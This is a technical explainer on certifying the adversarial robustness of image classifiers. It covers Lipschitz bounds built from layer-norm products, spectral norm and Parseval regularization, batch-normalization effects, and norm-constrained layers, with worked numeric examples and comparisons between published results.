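# Layer-norm products in training: penalties, constraints and certified robustness

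## How layer norms and a margin give a certified radius

A neural network classifier gives an input, such as an image, one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For many trained networks, an attacker can alter an image so slightly that it looks the same to a person but the network assigns it to a different class. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The norms of the network's layers can be used to rule out adversarial examples within some distance of a given input. A layer's norm is the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input, so the product of all the norms limits how fast the scores can change as the network's input changes. If the highest score leads the others by enough, no input change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction.

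The layer-norm certificate is attractive because it takes little compute, needing only one ordinary evaluation of the network once the norms are known. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a recurring pattern in which a defence without proofs works against the known attacks, then falls to a stronger or better-tuned one. Exact verification avoids this, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, which rules it out at useful sizes. Randomized smoothing, which certifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, while the layer-norm certificate is deterministic.

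### The quantities involved

Most of this work concerns images and measures input changes in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. A common test distance is 36/255, or about 0.141. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a change of that length could move one colour value by 36 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

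Write $F(x)$ for the vector of scores on input $x$, taken before any final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities). A number $L$ bounds the steepness of $F$ if

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all pairs of inputs } x, x'.$$

The smallest such number is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Any larger number is also a valid bound and still gives a certificate, but with a smaller radius.

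For a weight matrix $W$, the corresponding quantity is the *spectral norm* $\|W\|_2$, the matrix's largest singular value. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 2 and 1, so its spectral norm is 2.

The *margin* $M$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. At certification time the correct label is unavailable, so the margin is the top score minus the runner-up. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the input correctly.

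Papers then report up to three accuracies. *Clean accuracy* is ordinary test accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Attacked accuracy* is accuracy under the strongest input changes that a given attack found. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back within the allowed distance of the original. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that the quantity of interest, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and stably, lies between the certified and attacked accuracies. Attacked accuracy may be too high because an attack can miss a harmful change, and certified accuracy may be too low because a certificate can fail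 on a stable prediction.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose layer $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and the next layer $f$ has constant $L_f$. For any two inputs,

$$\|f(g(x))-f(g(x'))\|_2 \le L_f\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L_f L_g\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

So the Lipschitz constant of the composition is at most the product of the two constants, and repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the same rule for every ℓp norm.

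A layer that computes $Wx+b$ has Lipschitz constant $\|W\|_2$, because the bias $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another. A convolution is also linear, so its constant is the spectral norm of the matrix that represents it. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, also has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. If one value can fall into as many as $n$ windows, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives $\sqrt{n}$ instead. When a network adds two branches together, their constants add. A residual block adds its input to a transformation of that input, so its constant is 1 plus the transformation's constant.

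For a plain chain of layers with such activations the result is the *product bound*,

$$L = \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_K\|_2 .$$

Three layers with norms 1.5, 2 and 1.2 give $L = 3.6$. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) note in *Parseval Networks* that the product can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers of norm 2 give $L = 1{,}024$.

The bound can also be far above the true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has norm 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product of the norms is exact only when the first matrix sends a vector it stretches most to a direction the second stretches most. The bound's *looseness* is its ratio to the true constant, which is 4 here.

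### From the bound to a radius

Let $y$ be the winning class, $j$ any rival, and $\delta$ a change to the input. Write $\Delta = F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ for the change in the scores. The definition of $L$ gives $\|\Delta\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$, so in particular

$$\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_j^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The lead of $y$ over $j$ shrinks by at most $|\Delta_y|+|\Delta_j|$. For a fixed sum of squares, that sum is largest when the two terms are equal. Each is then $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$, and together they make $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead started at $M$ or more, so it stays positive for every rival as long as

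$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

This is Proposition 1 of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The √2 appears because two scores can change at once. In the worst case, the top score falls and a competing score rises by equal amounts, but they cannot both move by the full $L\|\delta\|_2$ because that bounds the movement of the whole score vector.

A cruder argument gives each class its own constant and lets the winner drop by its maximum while the rival climbs by its maximum. Leino and colleagues start from this version and then replace it with a tighter one. If both class constants equal $L$, the √2 becomes a 2. (The factor really is 2 in ℓ∞ distance, which measures a change by its largest single entry.)

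With $L = 3.6$ and a margin of 1.8, the radius is $1.8/(1.414 \times 3.6) = 0.354$. This certifies the prediction at 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424). With the cruder factor of 2, the radius would be 0.25, which is too small to certify 72/255. To certify 108/255 with the √2 factor, the network needs a margin of about 2.16 at the same $L$, or a bound $L$ of about 3.0 at the same margin.

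The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the bound. Doubling every weight in the last layer raises the margin to 3.6 and the bound to 7.2, so the radius is still 0.354. Neither a large margin nor a small bound is evidence of robustness by itself.

### A tighter version for the last layer

The general argument allows the scores to move in any direction. In most classifiers, though, the scores come from a final weight matrix with one row $w_i$ per class, applied to the features $h(x)$ that the earlier layers compute. The lead of $y$ over $i$ is then $(w_y-w_i)\cdot h(x)$ plus a constant. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, the lead can change by at most $\|w_y-w_i\|_2\,L_{\text{sub}}\|\delta\|_2$, and the radius becomes

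$$\min_{i\ne y}\ \frac{F_y(x)-F_i(x)}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y-w_i\|_2} .$$

This version is never worse than the first, because the length of $w_y-w_i$ is at most √2 times the last layer's norm. The difference $w_y-w_i$ is the transposed last matrix times a vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2.

In the worked example $L_{\text{sub}} = 1.5 \times 2 = 3$, and the general formula allows for a row difference of length up to $1.414 \times 1.2 = 1.70$. If the rows of the winner and the runner-up differ by a vector of length 1.3, the radius against the runner-up is $1.8/(3 \times 1.3) = 0.462$, which is above 108/255. The certified radius is the minimum over all rival classes, because a class with a lower score than the runner-up may have a row further from the winner's and therefore a smaller radius. For a linear classifier $L_{\text{sub}}$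 is 1, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### Estimating a spectral norm

All of this needs the largest singular value of each layer's matrix, and a full singular value decomposition at every training step is expensive. The usual substitute is *power iteration*. Start from a random vector $u$ and repeat:

1. Divide $u$ by its length.
2. Compute $v = Wu$ and record $\sigma = \|v\|_2$.
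3. Replace $u$ with $W^\top v$.

Each round multiplies $u$ by $W^\top W$, which amplifies the direction $W$ stretches most by the largest factor, so $u$ turns towards that direction and $\sigma$ approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1, starting with equal components in both directions gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues run one round per step and reuse $u$ in the next step, which works because the weights change little between steps.

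The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because $u$ has length 1 at every round and so $\|Wu\|_2$ cannot exceed the norm. (Luo and colleagues at one point incorrectly describe power iteration as giving an upper-bound estimate.) Underestimating the norm is dangerous for a certificate because $L$ is in the denominator of the radius. If each of the three layer norms in the example came out 10% too low, the computed bound would be 2.62 instead of 3.6 and the radius 0.485 instead of 0.354, so the network would be certified at 108/255 when the margin formula does not support it.

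### Why an ordinary network gets almost no certificate

The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014), one of the papers that first described adversarial examples. The paper bounded each layer's Lipschitz constant by its operator norm and computed these norms for a well-known 2012 ImageNet classifier. They were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers.

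None of these looks alarming alone, but their product is about 793,000. With a margin of 10, the certified radius is roughly 0.000009. The product also omits contrast-normalization layers, for which the same paper derives a separate constant that can be large.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but that large bounds do not show that any exist. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training to improve generalization. Cisse and colleagues observe that this suggestion came with no experiment or algorithm.

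One problem with an ordinarily trained network is that its margin can be steep. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image and find that it falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No valid certificate at that image can exceed 0.07, whatever the method, and any valid $L$ for the network must be at least about 100. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the usual cross-entropy loss falls when the scores on correctly classified inputs grow and has no term for how quickly they change between inputs.

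The other is looseness. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the usual way and certified a median radius of 0.012, but an attack needed a median input change of 0.97 to fool the network, about 80 times as much. The attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so some of the gap may come from its failure to find closer examples, but looseness is the more likely source of most of it. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) shows that the product can lose a further factor at each activation layer.

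Leino and colleagues report accuracies that show both problems. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, a standard network has 85.7% clean accuracy, 31.9% accuracy under attack and 0.0% certified accuracy. The attack removes 53.8 points, which even a perfect certificate could not recover unless the network changed. The other 31.9 points come from inputs on which both the attack and the certificate failed. Some of those predictions may be stable, but the bound is too large to prove it.

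### Stability and correctness

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, a certified radius of 0.354 guarantees that it also classifies every image within 0.354 of that one as a dog. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at prediction time, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close.

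Certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network also classifies correctly, according to the test labels, because a large average radius does not show that the predictions are correct. A network that returns the same scores for every input, with one class scored highest, has an unlimited certified radius everywhere but only 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. A network may also be hard to fool even though its layer norms are too large to prove it.

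### Where training can intervene

Training can affect the certified radius $M/(\sqrt2 L)$ in three ways. One is to add a penalty on the layer norms to the loss, which pushes $L$ down but still allows a larger $L$ where that improves accuracy. The penalty doesn't fix $L$ at a particular value, so someone still has to measure the norms after training.

A constraint instead fixes each layer's norm, usually at 1, either by building the weight matrix so that it cannot exceed the limit or by restricting the optimizer to matrices within it. The bound is then known before training starts, and only the margin can vary. The constraint alone does not make the certificates useful. Brau and colleagues warn that if training ignores the margins, the certified radii can be correct but all close to zero.

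An input is certified at distance $\varepsilon$ when the winning class's score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. The training loss can penalize any example whose margin is smaller than this, with $L$ computed from the network's current weights. Training then discourages unnecessarily large layer norms as well as small margins.

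## Adding a penalty on layer norms to the training loss

The most direct way to lower the product bound is to penalize large layer norms during training. Two papers from 2017 did this in different ways. Spectral norm regularization penalizes each layer's largest singular value, while Parseval regularization pushes all of a layer's singular values towards 1.

### Spectral norm regularization

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add the squared spectral norms to the ordinary training loss:

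$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2^2 .$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They aimed for higher accuracy on unseen images, hypothesizing that a network generalizes better if its output changes little when its input changes little. They did not compute certificates.

Training with this penalty requires its gradient. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of $W$, $v$ the unit vector that $W$ stretches most, and $u$ the unit vector along $Wv$, so that $\sigma = u^\top W v$. A small change $dW$ changes $\sigma$ by $u^\top dW\, v$ to first order, so the gradient of $\sigma^2/2$ is $\sigma u v^\top$. Subtracting a small multiple of this matrix lowers the largest singular value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if $W$ has singular values 2 and 1, one step on the penalty with learning rate 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces the larger to 1.998.

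At each training step, one round of power iteration per layer, starting from the $v$ saved at the previous step, estimates $\sigma$, $u$ and $v$. The optimizer then adds $\lambda\sigma u v^\top$ to the gradient of the loss. Yoshida and Miyato found one round per step sufficient. Their printed formula for $\sigma$, a ratio of two vector lengths, is inverted and converges to $1/\sigma$. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, such an estimate takes about as much computation as one more image in the mini-batch, which is negligible for batches of 64 or more.

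Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared singular values, so it shrinks a matrix in every direction. Yoshida and Miyato argue that this can destroy information about the input, whereas their penalty shrinks the matrix only in the direction that matters for sensitivity. The penalty can therefore be much stronger. They used $\lambda = 0.01$, against $10^{-4}$ for weight decay, so the pull on the largest singular value was 100 times as strong. In a DenseNet, a network with dense connections between layers, a weight matrix trained with the penalty had nearly equal singular values. Weight decay made the singular values smaller but left a few much larger than the rest.

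The penalty acts on the sum of the squared layer norms, whereas the certificate depends on the product of the norms. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. The example network with norms 1.5, 2 and 1.2 has a sum of squares of 7.69. Rescaling the layers so that each norm is about 1.53 lowers the sum to 7.05 but leaves the product at 3.6.

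For a convolution, Yoshida and Miyato reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and penalize that matrix's norm instead of the convolution's own norm. The convolution's norm can be larger, by a factor of up to 3 for an ordinary 3-by-3 kernel.

Their experiments tested four combinations of three kinds of network and three image datasets, comparing the penalty with weight decay, adversarial training and no regularization. With mini-batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four combinations. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, it reached 69.7%, against 67.1% for weight decay. With mini-batches of 64, weight decay did better than the penalty in two of the four. This is decent evidence that the penalty helps clean accuracy when batches are large. It is little evidence about robustness, because the paper reports no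 attacks on the trained networks.

### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks* had robustness as its goal from the start. If all singular values of a weight matrix equal 1, the layer's norm is 1 and the product bound cannot grow with depth. The penalty for each layer is

$$R_\beta(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the norm is the square root of the summed squared entries. A matrix with more columns than rows can never satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so for that shape the condition is $WW^\top = I$, meaning that the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The two versions of the penalty then differ only by a constant and have the same gradient.

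Cisse and colleagues could have added $R_\beta$ to the loss, but they apply it separately. After each ordinary gradient step on the loss, they take one descent step on the penalty:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W .$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $s + \beta s(1-s^2)$, so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise, and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With $\beta = 0.0003$, which the paper used on CIFAR images, a singular value of 2 drops by 0.0018 per step and one of 0.5 rises by about 0.0001.

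The update needs only matrix products, but these take a lot of computation for wide fully connected layers. The paper therefore updates only a random subset of rows at each step. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so sampling 30% of them, which worked well in the paper's fully connected networks, takes about 9% as much. For convolutions, the paper applies the same update to the reshaped kernel and divides the layer's output by a constant that accounts for the worst-case overlap between kernel positions.

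Orthogonal weights do not keep a residual network's constant at 1, because each block adds its input to its transformation's output. A block whose transformation has constant 1 has constant 2, and twelve such blocks give 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are learned, non-negative and add up to 1, so the block's constant is at most 1. After each gradient step, the training code moves these weights to the nearest pair that meets the conditions. For instance, it changes 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4.

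### Why near-orthogonality is no guarantee

Brau and colleagues point out that with a coefficient of ½, the Parseval update becomes the Björck–Bowie iteration, a standard exact algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. A singular value of 0.5 then moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds. Running several rounds after every training step takes a lot of computation, so Parseval training takes one very small step, and the loss gradient keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality.

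The loss gradient and the update usually balance at a singular value other than 1. Ignoring momentum, a singular value stays at 1.1 if the loss gradient raises it by as much per step as the update lowers it, which is $0.0003 \times 1.1 \times 0.21$, or about 0.00007. At the paper's initial learning rate of 0.1, this takes a loss gradient of only 0.0007 in that direction. By the end of training, the learning rate has fallen to 0.0008 and the required gradient has grown to 0.087, so the weights should finish closer to orthogonal than they were early on.

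The histograms in *Parseval Networks* show singular values tightly concentrated around 1, but small excesses multiply across layers. If 28 layers each have a largest singular value of 1.1, the product is 14.4, and assuming a product of 1 would make the certified radii 14 times too large. A valid certificate requires measuring the layer norms after training, as it would for any other network.

### How the Parseval tests measured robustness

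The paper tested fully connected networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which in a single step changes every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The paper measures the size of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where 40 means the change's norm is 1% of the image's and 33 means 2.2%.

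On CIFAR-10, the network with both orthogonality and weighted averages reached 96.28% clean accuracy, against 95.63% for the ordinary network. At a ratio of 40 it scored 81.76% against 76.62%, and the gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 55.41% against 44.62%. At a ratio of 33 on CIFAR-10, its lead shrank to about two points (69.10% against 67.21%), while an ordinary network with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, reached 84.87%. The version with orthogonality but no weighted averages scored 61.38% at this ratio, below the ordinary network.

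These accuracies were measured under a weak attack, a single gradient step, which misses many harmful changes that an iterative attack would find. Cisse and colleagues chose it partly to represent an attacker who does not know the network. They proved that the average loss under attack exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a constant times $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. But they never computed $L$ for a trained network or certified any predictions, so the experiments do not show whether the smaller layer norms would have supported a useful certificate.

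### The comparison on SVHN

Tsuzuku and colleagues ran the missing test a year later. They trained the same 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN in four ways: with weight decay, with Parseval regularization, with spectral norm regularization, and with their own Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), which adds the certificate's required margin to the wrong classes' scores before computing the loss. They then ran 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for small input changes that cause misclassification. The table gives accuracy in percent for changes of three ℓ2 sizes.

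| Size of the change | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm regularization | LMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The two norm penalties perform about the same as weight decay in practice. Spectral norm regularization scores 1.3 points higher than weight decay at a perturbation size of 0.2 and slightly lower at the larger sizes, and Parseval scores lower at all three. LMT lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raises accuracy at 0.5 by 34 points.

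The certified radii show the same pattern. With LMT, more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. Tsuzuku and colleagues report that they could not certify anything of that order for the other three networks, but they give no figures. A radius of 0.029 is only about a fifth of the common test distance of 36/255.

This result comes from one network on one dataset, with penalty weights copied from the original papers ($\lambda = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$). Those values were not chosen for robustness to this attack, and a stronger penalty might have done better. Still, the result shows that the settings that helped clean accuracy in 2017 add almost no robustness against a competent attack.

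Tsuzuku and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that the penalties do nothing to enlarge margins and that batch normalization cancels their effect on the weights. LMT addresses both problems, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gap.

### Margins can shrink with the norms

A penalty that only scales down the weight matrices (and the biases to match) does not change the certified radius. If it lowers every norm in the three-layer example by 20%, the product falls from 3.6 to 1.84 and the margin from 1.8 to 0.92, so the radius is still 0.354.

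A norm penalty enlarges the radius only if it shrinks the directions that a layer stretches most by more than it shrinks the directions that separate the classes. This can happen when the largest singular values don't help classification, but neither penalty includes the margin, so nothing steers training towards that outcome. Cross-entropy counteracts a general shrinking of the scores, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions and a higher loss, but it does so by restoring the norms as well as the margins.

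Tsuzuku and colleagues raise this rescaling problem against Parseval networks. They also object to forcing every singular value towards 1, because a layer can then no longer discard useless features, which an attacker may exploit. Cisse and colleagues had seen the same behaviour as a strength because it made better use of the network's capacity. In the third layer of their fully connected network on CIFAR-10, 99% of the variation in the activations took up 82% of the available dimensions, compared with 0.5% under weight decay. The SVHN results slightly favour the objection, but the differences between Parseval training and weight decay are too small to settle the question.

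### Batch normalization cancels the penalty

Batch normalization is a standard layer that usually follows a convolution. During training it shifts and rescales each channel so that its values over the current mini-batch have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies the channel by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset. After training, the layer uses stored averages of the mean and variance, so it multiplies channel $i$ by a fixed number. Its norm is the largest of these multipliers,

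$$\max_i \frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}} ,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the stored variance of the channel before normalization and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) draws attention to the consequence that the multiplier is large when a channel's variance is small.

Suppose a convolution has norm 2, its output channels have standard deviation 0.5, and $\gamma_i = 1$. Batch normalization multiplies the channels by 2, so the two layers contribute a factor of 4 to the product bound. If a penalty halves the convolution's weights, its norm falls to 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.25, and the multiplier rises to 4. The penalty is now a quarter of its previous value, but the factor is still 4 and the network computes the same function. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that both 2017 papers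 used batch normalization in their experiments but left it out of the quantity they controlled.

Batch normalization exactly cancels a change in a convolution's scale, but not other changes. If a penalty lowers only the convolution's largest singular value, the channel variances fall by less, and the batch normalization's multipliers offset only part of the reduction in the norm. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) found this in practice when it trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on a tighter bound on the convolution's norm. The norm of each convolution combined with its batch normalization also fell.

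Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*. For any depth, there are exactly orthogonal weights that give a network with batch normalization a Lipschitz constant exponential in its depth, even without nonlinear activations. The proof uses two nearly identical batches, one lying entirely in a lower-dimensional space and the other extending very slightly outside it. Repeated normalization magnifies the part outside. The theorem treats the network as a function of a whole batch, with the variances recomputed from that batch, as happens during training. Orthogonal weights alone therefore do not guarantee that a batch-normalized network stays stable while it trains. The theorem does not apply to a deployed network with stored variances, whose batch normalization layers have fixed and computable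 norms.

The obvious remedy is to count the batch normalization layer too. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the norm formula above and uses it to limit $\gamma_i$ along with the weights. However, networks whose batch normalization layers were limited to norm 1 tended to diverge or failed to train at all in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), which instead caps each layer's multiplier at a learned value. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the norm of the convolution and its batch normalization together, as a single linear layer. This gives a smaller bound than multiplying their separate norms, and rescaling cannot reduce a penalty on the combined norm.

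### Choosing the penalty weight

Yoshida and Miyato chose $\lambda$ by grid search for good performance across all their networks and batch sizes, and Cisse and colleagues chose $\beta$ by performance on validation images. These criteria don't suit a network meant to be certified, because the penalty weight that maximizes clean accuracy will usually be too small. Certified accuracy on held-out images at the radius of interest is a better criterion. One can train networks with several penalty weights, each perhaps three times the last, and record each network's clean accuracy, product bound with batch normalization included, median margin, and median certified radius.

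The median radius shows whether the penalty is working. If the bound drops from 100 to 10 while the median margin drops from 5 to 0.5, the radius stays at 0.035 and the penalty has only rescaled the network. A larger penalty weight will not help, and the loss needs a term for the margin. If the convolution norms fall but the norms of the convolutions combined with their batch normalization do not, the penalty is acting on the wrong quantity. If the radius grows but clean accuracy collapses, the penalty weight is too large. Plotting the norms and margins on a logarithmic scale during training helps because equal proportional falls appear as parallel lines.

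### Later uses

Norm penalties are still used mainly where the exact value of the bound isn't needed. One such setting is continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks and gradually loses its ability to learn new ones. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a Parseval-type penalty to counter this, because weight norms otherwise grow from task to task and the gradient no longer passes well through the layers. The singular values only need to stay near 1.

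Randomized smoothing is another way to certify robustness, and it needs no bound on the layer norms. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds a spectral penalty to training on noisy images to improve the resulting certificates. Computing every layer's norm at each step was still too slow for its purposes, so it uses a faster penalty on the whole network at once, built from the correlations between weights. This penalty relies on the added noise being equally strong in all directions.

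For the layer-norm certificate, a penalty is most useful when an existing network's architecture cannot change. It is easy to add and can reduce unnecessarily large norms, but it must be combined with a loss that rewards large margins.

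## Fixing every layer's norm: spectral normalization, clipping and orthogonal layers

A stricter alternative to a penalty is to fix every layer's norm in advance, nearly always at 1. The product bound is then 1 throughout training, and a prediction's certified radius is its margin divided by √2. Choosing 1 loses nothing, because a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ is $K$ times a 1-Lipschitz function, and multiplying every score by $K$ does not change the certified radius.

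Once every layer's norm is limited, the difficulty is getting a large margin between the class scores. A layer can respect the limit and still shrink most of what passes through it, and a stack of such layers changes its output much more slowly than the limit allows. The scores then stay close together, so the certified radii stay small. Stricter constraints on the weights bring the network closer to the limit, but they usually take more computation.

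### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\|W\|_2} .$$

The optimizer adjusts $W$, while the layer multiplies its input by $\bar W$, whose largest singular value is 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced spectral normalization in 2018 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Limiting how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input makes the two networks easier to train. Farnia and colleagues combined spectral normalization with adversarial training in 2019. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) cites both papers in its list of ways to build 1-Lipschitz layers.

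Power iteration supplies the norm $\sigma$ and the singular vectors $u$ and $v$, as it does for the spectral norm penalty. The gradient then has to pass back through the division. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar W$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(G-\langle G,\bar W\rangle\,uv^\top\right),$$

where $\langle G,\bar W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This matrix is perpendicular to $W$, because scaling $W$ up or down leaves $\bar W$ unchanged and so cannot affect the loss.

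Dividing a layer by its estimated $\sigma$ gives it a norm of 1 only if the estimate is accurate. If power iteration underestimates $\sigma$ by 5%, the normalized layer has a norm of about 1.05. Dividing a convolution by the norm of its reshaped kernel can also leave the convolution's own norm above 1, the same gap that affects Yoshida and Miyato's penalty. In both cases, the bound of 1 is unproven until someone checks the norms of the final layers.

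### Clipping

Clipping is more lenient because it acts only on layers that exceed a limit $\lambda$. Gouk, Frank and colleagues proposed it in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. After each optimizer step, the training code replaces $W$ with

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/\lambda)} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this halves a matrix of norm 2 and leaves a matrix of norm 0.8 unchanged, whereas spectral normalization would scale the latter up to norm 1. The limit can be larger than 1, but the bound on the product of the norms then grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 58 for ten layers with $\lambda = 1.5$.

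Despite its name, this operation shrinks every singular value of an oversized matrix. With a limit of 1, singular values of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, although the closest matrix within the limit (by summed squared differences between entries) has singular values 1 and 1. Training that rescales after each gradient step can therefore settle on the wrong matrix. Suppose the loss falls when either singular value rises, but ten times as fast for the larger one, so the best matrix within the limit has singular values 1 and 1. A gradient step raises the larger value from 1 to $1+10h$ and the smaller from $s$ to $s+h$, and the rescaling divides both by $1+10h$. The smaller value stops changing when $s(1+10h) = s+h$, which gives $s = 0.1$.

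Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) describe this failure in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* and find that normalizing inside the forward pass, as Miyato and colleagues do, works better in practice than rescaling after each update. In the example above, it reaches the right answer because the loss is computed from the normalized value $s_2/s_1$, so training keeps increasing $s_2$ until it equals $s_1$.

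A method that lowers only the singular values above the limit also avoids the problem, but on a convolution it takes many iterations that each require a lot of computation. Li and colleagues therefore ran it only once every 100 updates, and they call it intractable for large networks.

In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) object that projecting the weights in this way gives no guarantee for the whole network until training converges. The objection is fair if the norms are rough estimates, but with exact norms the limit holds after every rescaling.

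### Gradient attenuation

A layer with norm 1 cannot lengthen a vector, but it can still shorten some. During training, backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its output's derivatives with respect to its input. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, none can lengthen the gradient, so when one layer shortens it, the others cannot restore its length. This shrinking is called gradient attenuation.

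Take a layer with 64 inputs and outputs, one singular value of 1 and 63 of 0.1. It satisfies the norm constraint exactly. A gradient with equal components in all 64 singular directions leaves it with

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+63\times 0.01}{64}} \approx 0.16$$

of its original length. The next layer can preserve what remains only if its own strong direction lines up with this layer's.

Attenuation also shrinks certificates directly. In a two-class network, the sign of a single score can decide the class. If the score's gradient has length 0.2 everywhere between an image and the decision boundary, the score is at most 0.2 times the distance to the boundary. With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the certificate then covers at most a fifth of that distance.

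A layer is *gradient norm preserving* if $\|J^\top g\|_2 = \|g\|_2$ for every gradient $g$, where $J$ is its Jacobian. A square weight matrix has this property exactly when it is orthogonal. A stack of such layers also has it, so Li and colleagues recommend building the whole network from them.

To test the idea, they trained the same convolutional networks with several kinds of layer. When they rescaled each convolution to a norm of at most 1, training pushed many of its singular values to 0, even though the layer could have learned orthogonal weights. Orthogonal layers keep all singular values at 1 by construction. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 36/255, the larger network certified 58.7% of test images with orthogonal convolutions and 53.6% with rescaled ones.

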